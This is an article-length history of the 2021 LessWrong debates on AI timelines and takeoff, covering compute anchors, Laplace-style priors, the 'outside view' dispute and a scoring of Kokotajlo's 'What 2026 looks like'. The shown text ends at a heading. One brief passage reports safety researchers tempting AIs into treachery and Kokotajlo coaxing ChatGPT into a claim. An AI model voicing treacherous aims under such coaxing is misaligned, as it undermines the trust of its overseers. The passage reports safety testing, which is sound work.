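# The 2021 debate on LessWrong about AI timelines and takeoff

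## March 2021: would a trillion times more compute be enough?

The 2021 debate on AI timelines and takeoff was an argument among a small group of researchers about when AI would transform the world, and how suddenly. Most of it took place on LessWrong, a public forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for essays on reasoning and, increasingly, on the dangers of advanced AI. "Timelines" are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level, usually stated as probabilities by date. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI's effects on the world go from modest to overwhelming. People who agreed about the date could still disagree about how long and how smooth takeoff would be. Most participants had in mind transformative AI (TAI), which would bring about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

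Two events in 2020 shaped the debate. In June, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model whose abilities came largely from its size. Training it had taken about 10^23 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers). A month later Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, finished a long draft report that tried to forecast TAI from compute, the amount of calculation used. On 1 March 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher investigating timelines for the Center on Long-Term Risk, posted a thought experiment about the number in her report that he thought mattered most.

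### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, split the problem in two. How much compute would it take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020? And when will somebody be able to afford that much? Nobody could measure the first quantity, so she compared it with things in biology that had already produced intelligence: a brain, a human lifetime, the genome, evolution. For the anchors on which she put most weight, she used a formula:

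training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model does per second of its own experience. Cotra centred it on 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and her central figure of 3 × 10^14 is slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. K·P^α is the number of training examples, which grows almost in proportion to P (α is about 0.8). H, the "effective horizon", is how much experience it takes to tell whether the model is doing well. Next-word predictions can be scored immediately, but a model learning to master new skills might need months of experience before each assessment. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. Raising it from seconds to years raises the median requirement from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP.

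She then gave each anchor a weight:

| Anchor | What fixes the training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Calculation in one brain from birth to age 32 (10^24 FLOP), times about 1,000 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A model on the scale of the brain, with feedback in seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | The same calculation per second, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
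| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback in hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback in months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | All calculation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons (10^41 FLOP) | 10% |
| None | More than evolution | 10% |

Before combining these distributions, Cotra set the probability of requirements below 10^23 FLOP to about zero and reduced the probability of those up to 10^27. She reasoned that if 10^23 FLOP were enough, some company would already have built transformative AI. The combined distribution has its median near 10^35 FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) above GPT-3. Kokotajlo got that figure by measuring her graph with a ruler.

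The second half of the model projects how fast the world will reach such amounts of compute. Kokotajlo, answering a reader, recalled Cotra's projections roughly as follows: the price of compute halves every two and a half years, better algorithms have a similar effect, and companies' willingness to spend adds a one-time gain of up to five OOMs. Over thirty years, the price would halve twelve times, a gain of 3.6 OOMs. Algorithms would add about the same, and the full five from spending would bring the total to just over twelve OOMs by 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave her original forecast for TAI as a median of about 2050, with roughly a 15% chance by 2036.

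### Five things to build with 10^35 FLOP

Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) begins with a fairy who visits Earth in 2016 and makes every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. Over the next five years, researchers have the same ideas they had in reality. Kokotajlo asks what they could build, and how likely it is that something they built would amount to TAI by the end of 2020. The second question restates Cotra's median, so anyone who shares her distribution should answer about 50%.

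Kokotajlo sketched five projects. OmegaStar is a giant version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Its network is ten million times larger, about the size of a human brain, and it learns to play all 30,000 games in the Steam store and to predict text and video. Crystal Nights, named after a short story, reruns evolution in a virtual world. Cotra's estimate for evolution is 10^41 FLOP, so the designers have to use a million times less compute than evolution did. Kokotajlo suggested starting with animals that already have large brains, reducing the amount of food big brains require, and giving out food for solving puzzles.

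Skunkworks uses the compute for engineering. It runs more detailed simulations, which use a million times more compute, and searches through a thousand variants of a design for a thousand generations. NASA had already flown antennas designed by this kind of search. Kokotajlo admitted he wasn't sure Skunkworks would be a big deal. Neuromorph starts from a brain scan, fills in the missing detail at random but in a biologically plausible way, and runs the result. Simulating a whole brain with a detailed model of neurons takes about 10^17 FLOP per second, or about 10^25 FLOP for a simulated year, so the compute is enough for 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains.

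Amp(GPT-7) is the project closest to what companies later built. It begins with a language model of 10^17 parameters trained on 10^17 pieces of data. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per piece of data:

6 × 10^17 × 10^17 = 6 × 10^34 FLOP

Kokotajlo then arranged calls to this model into what he termed a bureaucracy: some calls break a task into parts, others do the parts, others put the results together, and the whole keeps notes to itself and pursues a written mission. He imagined 50,000 different bureaucracies, each running for 10^8 calls (about three years, at a second a call), with the best ones reproducing for 50,000 generations:

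50,000 × 50,000 × 10^8 × 6 × 10^17 = 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP

That exceeds the budget, but a reader pointed out that just running a model takes two FLOP per parameter, not six. Kokotajlo accepted the correction, which lowers the search to 5 × 10^34 FLOP and the total for both stages to 1.1 × 10^35. The same reader's second objection is more serious. The calculation is based on one token (a fragment of a word) per call, but useful calls run to hundreds or thousands of tokens. At a thousand tokens per call, the search would have to shrink a thousandfold.

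Kokotajlo's answer to the second question was 90%. His inside view was 99%, before he allowed for unknown unknowns and for the people who disagreed with him.

The gap between 50% and 90% changes the forecast dates. If someone answers 80% and keeps the shape of Cotra's curve below 10^35, every probability in that region grows by a factor of 1.6 (80/50). Cotra's forecast reached 30% a little after 2040, and 30% times 1.6 is 48%, so the median moves from 2050 to about 2040. Kokotajlo thought this shift was conservative, because someone who believes 10^35 is very probably enough shouldn't draw a curve that climbs steadily up to that point and then drops sharply.

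### The replies

Nearly everyone who answered the poll under the post agreed with Kokotajlo, which surprised him. The doubters spoke up in conversation and in the comments. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, criticized Neuromorph. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and at Kokotajlo's price per neuron, a small search with 100 generations of 100 simulated worms, each run for a day, would cost about three dollars. Shah asked why nobody had produced a working worm. Kokotajlo replied that worms are harder per neuron, because a genome can specify each of 302 cells individually but can't do that for a human brain. Shah answered that even if this made the search a hundred times more expensive, it would cost only $300. He also argued that engineers do not usually make much better artifacts than evolution does, and that copying an expensive one with current technology might take more than twelve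 OOMs. Kokotajlo conceded that Neuromorph was the weakest of the five, though he still gave it better than even odds.

After more conversations, he added his own objection, which was that the scaling laws, the regular curves along which language models had improved with size, might break. The LSTM, an earlier type of network, had arguably levelled off like this. He put the chance of the scaling laws breaking within the next six OOMs at perhaps 20%, and thought Amp(GPT-7) would probably fail if they did.

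The best criticism of the examples came later, from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in a review that Raemon's *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* quotes at length. Nostalgebraist liked the question, because forecasters usually fix a technology and ask how much compute it needs, and starting from the compute instead reveals cases where the same amount could produce something better. But the five projects, he wrote, "describe inputs, not outcomes". Fifty thousand generations sounds like a lot, but so does the 1,600 or so that a bureaucracy search could have run on GPT-3's training compute, with each run lasting a subjective day. Nobody had tried that, and the post doesn't explain why the larger search should succeed if the smaller one wouldn't. Kokotajlo largely agreed. He had hoped for objections to particular designs, and he had also been uneasy about arguing too forcefully,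 in public, that a given design for AGI would work. The 90% therefore rests mostly on a reader's sense that numbers this large must be enough, and readers differed on that. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher who had written his own report on AI risk, put the chance at 65%.

A more technical dispute was about what follows even if Kokotajlo is right. In *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Gyrodiot (2021) took his case to depend on the world getting a trillion times more compute soon. Kokotajlo answered that he didn't expect this. He said that the next six or so orders of magnitude (OOMs) mattered most, and that learning twelve are enough should raise one's estimate of the chance that six are enough. One of the reviewers was unconvinced, and asked why being shown how to make something with 10^12 dollars should make anyone more confident of making it with 10^6.

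Kokotajlo's reply was about how to redistribute probability after ruling out some possibilities. For example, someone guessing how much steel a local bridge will need might know only that the answer is between a hundred tons and a billion. If they learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons, they can rule out the larger guesses. They should then spread the probability they had given those guesses over all the remaining amounts, including the small ones, rather than put it all just under 450,000 tons.

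Another commenter showed that ruling out one outcome doesn't always raise the others in proportion. In the example, two coins are tossed. Heads on the first scores 1, tails then heads scores 2, and two tails score 3, so the chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. Learning that the second coin came up heads rules out a 3. Spreading the lost 25 points in proportion would give 67% and 33%, but the right answer is 50% and 50%, because the second coin carries no information about the first. TAI within a few orders of magnitude might be like the first coin, depending on some surprising synergy between methods that is unrelated to whether brute force would work at 10^35.

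The two moved closer without fully agreeing. The commenter accepted that the chance of TAI within six OOMs should rise somewhat, though less than proportionately. Kokotajlo retreated to a different, more defensible argument.

Anyone who gives 80% to twelve OOMs being enough but only 20% to six must put 60 points on the six OOMs between, and must think a requirement of eleven far more likely than one of thirteen. He thought this distribution was overconfident given how little anybody knew. He repeated the point in a comment on *Highlights and Prizes*, arguing that if 30 points move from above twelve OOMs to below, some must land in the first six. This supports a shift towards earlier dates, but not one of exactly ten years, which depends on the proportional rule.

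### Yudkowsky's attack on the anchors

Kokotajlo had accepted Cotra's framework and disputed one number in it. Yudkowsky rejected the framework itself in a December 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He did not trust the anchors, and he expected new paradigms to make the calculation irrelevant before the 2050s. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a long summary of the exchange, adds a reason why a new paradigm should shorten the wait. Evolution found intelligence by blind chance, while a child learns a great deal from little experience. Yudkowsky expected research to become less like evolution and more like a child's learning, and so to need less compute.

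He also cited the record of such forecasts and "Platt's Law", the old joke that experts always place human-level AI about thirty years away. Cotra's forecast of 2050 was thirty years from 2020. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Cotra's employer, Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that the comparison with past attempts did little to undermine the report, which offers one tool for thinking about timelines and not an all-things-considered date. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he granted most of the specific weaknesses that critics had named but still found the method useful for setting limits. Platt's Law gives a reason to distrust the forecast but doesn't identify an error in it. The error that later came to light was in an input that had nothing to do with the anchors or Platt's Law.

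### Why the forecast came out late

By February 2026, Alexander (2026) no longer found a median in the 2050s plausible. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he judged that Cotra had been right about the difficult things: progress had come from compute, it had been smooth enough to measure, and her spending and price forecasts were close. He thought she had been wrong about algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that makes it possible to get the same result with less compute.

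Alexander's numbers come from a report card that John Crox published in 2025, using data from the research group Epoch AI. Crox was grading Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, which built on Cotra's and is separate from the statistical forecast Davidson published in 2021. By Alexander's figures, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Physical compute alone grew 3.6-fold, as much as they had expected for the total, and better algorithms multiplied that by 3.0.

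If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, twelve orders of magnitude take 12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6), or about 22 years. At 10.7-fold a year, they take about 12. The forecasters had assumed algorithmic gains of 1.3-fold a year. Correcting only that figure shortens the 22 years to 13, while correcting only the growth in physical compute shortens them to 18. Counting from 2020, the slower rate leads to 2042. Cotra's date was 2050 because she expected growth in spending to tail off. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave 2030 as the date for AGI.

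Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main component. Her chief source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed a slower rate because she reasoned that researchers improve fastest on narrow benchmarks they can optimise directly. Later research supported a faster rate, suggesting that gains are slower on easy tasks, where people have already found the easiest improvements, and faster at the frontier. Even without her downward adjustment, an estimate based on this source would have been well below 3.0.

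Alexander judged Yudkowsky partly right. No new paradigm had overturned the scaling laws. But Yudkowsky had argued that TAI would come before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because somebody replaced it, and the first possibility looked right. Nostalgebraist had also noted, almost in passing, that the algorithmic forecast had little support. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised Cotra for entering such inputs as single values instead of ranges, which made early dates look too unlikely.

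*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) gives a higher estimate of the gain in algorithmic efficiency, about sixfold a year. Over six years, algorithmic gains add about 2.9 OOMs at threefold a year and 4.7 at sixfold. Growth in physical compute at Epoch's rate of 3.6-fold a year would add another 3.3, for a total of between six and eight. That is well short of Kokotajlo's twelve, but it already matches or exceeds the six he had expected the world to cover by 2030.

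## March to June 2021: forecasting from past cases, and the dispute over the outside view

Cotra and Kokotajlo disagreed about how much compute a transformative model would need, but both reasoned from the details of machine learning. On 25 March 2021, Open Philanthropy published a forecast by Cotra's colleague Davidson that deliberately left those details out. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who had been isolated since 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field of AI, and had received only yearly figures for researchers and compute and the news that nobody had built AGI yet. He asked when this person should expect AGI, which he defined as programs that do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He called the approach an "outside view", meaning that it relied on the record of comparable cases.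 By June, people on LessWrong were arguing about that phrase too.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident one should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen on each of the past N days. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed at first that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After N sunrises, the chance of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the fraction of days with a sunrise if one adds two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

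For AGI, every year so far has been a failure. Counting from 1956, there were 64 failures by 2020, so the rule gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year. The chance of sixteen more failures, up to 2036, is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

or about 80%, which leaves 20% for AGI by 2036.

Davidson thought this was too high because Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. In 1956 it would have put the chance of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten, and very ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. Six decades of failure lower the estimate, but it started unreasonably high. The 91% figure also depends on treating each year as one trial. It would be 83% if a trial lasted two years and 99% if it lasted a month.

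His remedy was to let the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial, f. He kept one "virtual success", the imaginary sunrise in Laplace's rule, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. After n failed trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is then

1 / (1/f + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where f is 1/2. Davidson's central choice was 1/300 per calendar year, which amounts to even odds of success within the first 299 years. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/364. Over sixteen years nearly everything in the product cancels:

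1 − (363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379) = 1 − 363/379 = 16/379 ≈ 4.2%

The 64 failures lower the estimate only slightly, since without them a sixteen-year stretch would have had a 5.1% chance. Davidson used this to answer people who say AGI can't be near because AI researchers have been failing for decades. He argued that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 1% must have thought, before the research started, that it would probably take many centuries.

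### Where f comes from

To choose f, Davidson used four reference classes, or sets of past cases to which AGI might be compared.

| Reference class | Suggested f, per year | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a cautious estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
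| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the ambitious technologies, Davidson listed eleven successes, with a median of 75 years to completion, and then lowered f because the list left out failures. He included the technologies of 2020 as a check. If a field's intention to build something justified a high f, the same reasoning would apply to every other revolutionary technology that scientists were working on, and the forecaster would predict several revolutions a decade. The bound of 1/130 is based on the assumption that history contains two transformative developments, though Davidson allowed that there might be none comparable to AGI. The class of mathematical conjectures has the best data, but it resembles AGI the least.

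He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a probability between 1.5% and 8.9% by 2036. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought people could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year of AI research in 1960 involved far fewer people and far less compute than one in 2020. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in all the researcher-years so far. He set f so that if AI had grown like American research in general, at 4.3% a year, the forecast would stay the same. But he estimated from publication counts that AI was growing at about 11% a year, so each year contained roughly two and a half times the usual number of trials. The 64 years of failure then count as about 159, and the sixteen years to come as about 40:

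40 / (299 + 159 + 40) ≈ 8%

Growth adds failures to the past as well as chances to the future, which is why the forecast only doubles.

He also tried a 1% increase in the most compute anyone had used to develop a single system. He assumed that one doubling of researcher-years was worth about five doublings of compute. This gave a 7% chance by 2036 if the largest training run then cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion.

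A later starting point raises these figures. Suppose AGI is impossible below 10^21 FLOP, roughly what a brain does in two weeks. The failures of the 1960s then carry no information, because no computer was big enough to succeed. Suppose also that there are even odds of AGI by 10^41 FLOP, Cotra's figure for evolution, which is twenty orders of magnitude further up. GPT-3 had covered about 2.5 of those twenty, and cheaper computing plus a $100 million budget would add 3.3 by 2036:

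3.3 / (20 + 2.5 + 3.3) ≈ 13%

With the $100 billion budget it is 22%. Averaging several versions, Davidson put the compute-based forecast at 15%.

### Extensions and results

Davidson didn't know which of these rules was right, so he gave each a weight and updated the weights based on the failures, a method called a hyperprior. Rules that gave a high probability of AGI by 2020 lose weight. For example, with equal weights on f = 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, the average forecast is a 9.5% chance of AGI by 2036. After the update, the weight on 1/10 falls to 7% and the forecast drops to 5.4%.

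If one of the competing hypotheses is that AGI is impossible, a forecaster who otherwise expects AGI to be easy can end up with a lower forecast than a more pessimistic one. Someone who starts with 20% on "impossible" and otherwise expects AGI to be easy, with f = 1/10, should have moved to 67% on "impossible" by 2020, and should give AGI by 2036 only a 5.9% chance. A more pessimistic forecaster, with f = 1/100, moves only to 29% on "impossible" and gives AGI by 2036 a 6.3% chance.

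Davidson also modelled AGI as several independent tasks that must all be completed. Perhaps unexpectedly, having two tasks raises the forecast from 4.2% to 5.4%, provided the chance of success in the first hundred years stays fixed. Early success becomes less likely, so more of the hundred-year total falls in later decades. The model also leaves open how many of the tasks researchers have already completed.

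Davidson's final estimate put 30% of the initial weight on each of the three kinds of trial and 10% on AGI being impossible. It gave AGI about an 8% chance of arriving by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and about a 20% chance by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). Cotra's forecast for transformative AI had been roughly 15% by 2036 and 50% by about 2050. Part of the gap comes from the long tails of Davidson's distributions, which can't easily represent a belief that some date or amount of compute will almost certainly be enough. For example, a reader couldn't sensibly enter Kokotajlo's view that 10^35 FLOP had a 90% chance of being enough.

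### Is AGI a series of trials?

In June 2022 the research group Epoch AI published a plain explanation of the model, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy called the whole approach worthless because it treats every year as an equally good attempt, and because it isn't clear what the "first trial" of AGI was. The reader argued that inventions usually have no chance until their prerequisites exist, and become nearly inevitable soon after. Another commenter defended treating attempts like lottery tickets by citing Edison, who tried thousands of plant fibres for his light bulb until one worked. The critic replied that Edison came at the end of almost a century of work on electric light, and that thousands of ancient Greek inventors could have tried for hundreds of years without success.

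Davidson had anticipated the objection. He compared his model with one in which researchers must complete a sequence of steps, so that success is almost impossible at first. After about fifty years of effort, the two models gave yearly chances of success within a factor of two of each other. But the results are this close because the model with steps also assumes no knowledge of how many steps remain. Someone who thinks they can tell how close AI is to AGI has evidence that neither model uses.

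He said as much himself, and offered the result as a starting point to update with evidence about AI. Even a modest update made a difference, as his 8% probability of AGI by 2036 fell to 4.6% for someone in 2021 who was sure it wouldn't arrive by 2025. A commenter in a later LessWrong discussion suspected that funders, including Open Philanthropy, had skipped the updating and given the report far too much weight. The commenter thought this would help explain why funders' timelines seemed two to three times longer than the median safety researcher's, but called it a crude guess and gave no evidence of how funders had used the report.

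### "Taboo 'Outside View'"

In June, Kokotajlo (2021) asked people in *Taboo "Outside View"* to stop using the phrase altogether. He cited Davidson's four reference classes as a case where "outside view" referred to something definite, but he worried about how everyone else used it, himself included. Two years earlier, he had summarised the research on forecasting and urged his community to take the outside view far more often.

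In that research, the term basically meant reference-class forecasting, which is predicting how a project will turn out from how similar projects did, setting aside its details. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting tournaments identified the unusually accurate "superforecasters", advised people to start there and then adjust for the particulars. Yudkowsky, commenting on the essay, stressed that the evidence for the method came from a narrow range of cases. People are better at predicting how late they will be with this year's Christmas presents if they remember previous years, and superforecasters extend a steady twenty-year trend by another five years. He argued that the new example in both cases belongs with the old ones, whereas AGI has no such predecessors.

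By 2021, Kokotajlo had heard people apply the term "outside view" to extrapolating trends, averaging several methods, deferring to expert surveys or markets, correcting for a suspected bias, consulting a gut feeling about what is likely, and dismissing AI risk because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He included Cotra's biological anchors in both his list of things people called outside views and his list of things they called inside views.

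Kokotajlo thought this was harmful because it gave these other methods the good reputation of reference classes. For example, someone who suspects that their friends are biased towards early dates for AGI might move their own date back "on the outside view". They would be choosing the size of the correction by intuition and ignoring any biases in the other direction. That may be reasonable, but the forecasting tournaments are not evidence for it. Kokotajlo advised people to name the method they were using, as in "I'm deferring to the markets" or "this seems implausible to me, and that's intuition".

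Yudkowsky doubted that new words would help, because people would say "reference class" instead and pick the class that gave the answer they wanted. He proposed calling an argument an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from each other. Davidson's class of transformative technologies, which has two members at most, would surely fail this test.

The best defence of the old terms came in later reviews of the essay. One reviewer still found it useful to distinguish between arguments based on patterns, which look at the general shape of events, and arguments about mechanisms, which depend on a specific picture of how something works. The reviewer thought neither kind was automatically better. Another, Alex Altair, said that remembering to take the outside view often improved his own judgements, and that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy" without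 anyone proposing to ban them. He would have advised people to consider being more specific, and thought the slogan had made conversations worse. Kokotajlo called the milder advice sensible but stood by the ban because other people had told him it helped. The distinction between patterns and mechanisms seems worth keeping, but it gives no reason to trust one kind of argument more, and people had wanted the phrase to provide one.

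### How forecasters have done since

In October 2026, Todd scored eighteen months of AI predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026.

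Todd compared groups of people, and nobody recorded which methods they used, so we can't conclude from his comparison that the outside view did worse. Superforecasters also adjust for the particulars of a case, and experts also extrapolate trends. Todd traced many of his own misses to uncertainty, early in 2025, about whether a recent acceleration would last. He often forecast something between an extrapolation of the old trend and an extrapolation of the new one, and progress stayed on the new one.

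Nardo (2026) claims in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the people who predicted AI capabilities well did so by taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. If so, two approaches that people had called the outside view gave opposite advice, and extrapolating trends worked better than being suspicious of anything weird. That favours Kokotajlo's demand for specifics, though Nardo offers only an observation, without a controlled comparison.

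Not all forecasts have been too slow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters were fairly close on some other tests but 20 points too low on Cybench.

By spring 2026 the superforecasters had come to expect AGI slightly earlier than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance that this agreement would come before 2100. Assuming it does,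 the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

Because the 2050 date depends on that condition, multiplying the medians gives about a 40% chance of AGI by then, which is less than even. On the same condition, the experts gave a one-in-four chance of AGI by 2039, or about 20% overall. Davidson had started from about the same probability for the whole period to 2100.

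## August 2021: a year-by-year story of 2022 to 2026, and how it compares with events

Davidson's method gives a probability of AGI for every date but doesn't describe the years before it. Kokotajlo tried to describe them in *What 2026 looks like*, posted on 6 August 2021. It is an imagined history of the next five years, written in the present tense, that starts with the chatbots of 2022 and breaks off in 2026.

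### One year at a time

Kokotajlo began with the most plausible 2022 he could think of. He then took that year as given and wrote 2023, took both as given and wrote 2024, and so on. Because each chapter assumes the earlier ones came true, the whole story was unlikely from the start. If each of the five chapters had a 50% chance of being roughly right given the ones before, the chance of all five would be about 3%.

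Kokotajlo had several reasons for writing the story anyway. People argued about the future in abstractions, such as when GDP would accelerate or whether takeoff would be "multipolar" (many rival AI projects instead of one). He thought a concrete example could show that a possibility was more or less plausible than it had seemed. Most people who write stories about the future also choose an ending first and arrange events to reach it. Christiano had published stories about AI going badly, but they had no dates or numbers. Kokotajlo also quoted Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who wanted somebody to write down world GDP for every year until an intelligence explosion, but could only do it himself for a ridiculously fast takeoff.

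Kokotajlo expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from his account. In several places he had written something he found implausible because he couldn't think of anything better. But he asked anyone who held the errors against him to produce their own story from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate.

### From chatbots to Diplomacy

In Kokotajlo's story of 2022, the big companies have models about the size of GPT-3 that were trained on images as well as text. The companies have fine-tuned them, or trained them further, for particular uses such as answering questions or chatting. People pay for the chatbots because they are fun, though intellectuals find them shallow. Programmers are starting to build the bureaucracies he described in his March argument about compute, which divide a task among many calls to a model. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Kokotajlo later admitted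 that he had expected the public models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than they were.

In the story's 2023, training the largest model takes a year and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and revenue repays the cost within another year or so. Investors invest heavily in startups whose products mostly don't work yet. Collier (2026) went through the story with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview for the magazine Asterisk. She pointed out that training costs did pass $100 million and that OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $2 billion by the end of 2023, which few people predicted in 2021.

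The 2024 chapter has more mistakes. In it, no company trains anything substantially bigger, and the largest run uses about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than a hundred times as much as GPT-3. The hype fades because most of the people who enjoy chatbots already have one. New factories ease the chip shortage while the United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. Before Kamala Harris is elected president, political campaigns train models to write whatever moves opinion in random polls.

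Harris lost, and the export controls had come two years earlier, in late 2022. Collier noted that companies did train some bigger models in 2024 and that the chip shortage got worse, and Kokotajlo agreed. He had overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories.

He also said he had "basically missed" on propaganda. In 2021 he had seen technology companies using moderation to push public debate to the left, and he expected them to use AI for the same purpose. Instead, many of them stopped, and some switched sides. He still thought it possible that AI propaganda was having as large an effect as he had predicted without anyone noticing. If such an effect could go unnoticed, it is hard to say what would count against the prediction.

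The most impressive passage, in the chapter for 2025, describes companies that have lost interest in making models bigger and instead run them for longer, in bureaucracies of various designs, before they answer. Kokotajlo had also described models writing "notes to self". Researchers came to call these notes chain of thought, and the bureaucracies agent frameworks. He told Collier that he had simply asked what the obvious next step would be after each technology, and had been lucky with the exact years.

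Kokotajlo was wrong about how companies would develop agents. He thought they would train language models on games, starting with Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and betray each other. In his story, AI reaches expert level at Diplomacy in 2025. The program Cicero did so in 2022, although Kokotajlo recalled that it matched people only if they didn't know they were playing against an AI. Companies developed agents by training models on mathematics, programming and web research instead. He had not considered how much it costs to process the images in a video game, or how little a company would earn from a chatbot that could play one.

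He also underestimated algorithmic progress. In his story, better methods cut the compute needed to train a given model tenfold between 2020 and 2025, a rate he got by making Cotra's forecast about 50% faster. At the threefold yearly gain in Alexander's later figures, the cut over five years would be about 240-fold.

One smaller prediction came true almost exactly. In the story, safety researchers tempt AIs into treachery and get alarming results, but nobody is shocked, because it is just as easy to get an AI to say that Islam is true. Collier said that arguments like this happened a lot in 2025. Kokotajlo tried his own example on ChatGPT and, after a lot of coaxing, mostly succeeded.

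### A score for the first three years

In *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (February 2025), a LessWrong user graded the story's chapters for 2022 to 2024. They picked out 35 predictions and scored each for correctness (0 for wrong, 1 for ambiguous or a near miss, 2 for right) and difficulty (from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for something no trend pointed to). The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional quick search.

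| Year | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Total | Average correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.13 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 1.34 |

The bottom row adds up the yearly figures. The original table has incorrect totals of 8 partly right and 6 wrong, and the average correctness given in the text, 1.43, doesn't match the table either. Accuracy fell each year, as expected when each chapter builds on the last. The grader thought Kokotajlo had predicted technology better than its effects on society, and had somewhat underestimated what AI would be able to do.

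Multiplying correctness by difficulty gave an average score of 3.37 out of 10. A correct prediction that most experts already shared would score 4. The grader compared the 3.37 average with 2.50 for Isaac Asimov, whom the research group Arb had scored by the same method, but called the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average.

A stricter grader could easily have reached a lower total. One of the 35 predictions was that in 2022 "the hype is building". Another was that the largest training run of 2024 would use 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which the grader ranked among the three most impressive. The initial evidence for it was a model that had used 3.5 × 10^24, about a fourteenth as much. A commenter suggested Grok-2, at 3 × 10^25, but another model could have been larger. The grader also ranked among the top three the prediction that there would be no substantially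 bigger models in 2024, which Collier later counted as a miss. The grader did change several correctness scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, a forecaster then working with Kokotajlo, but Lifland didn't check all of the predictions carefully or endorse all the scores.

### The chapter for 2026

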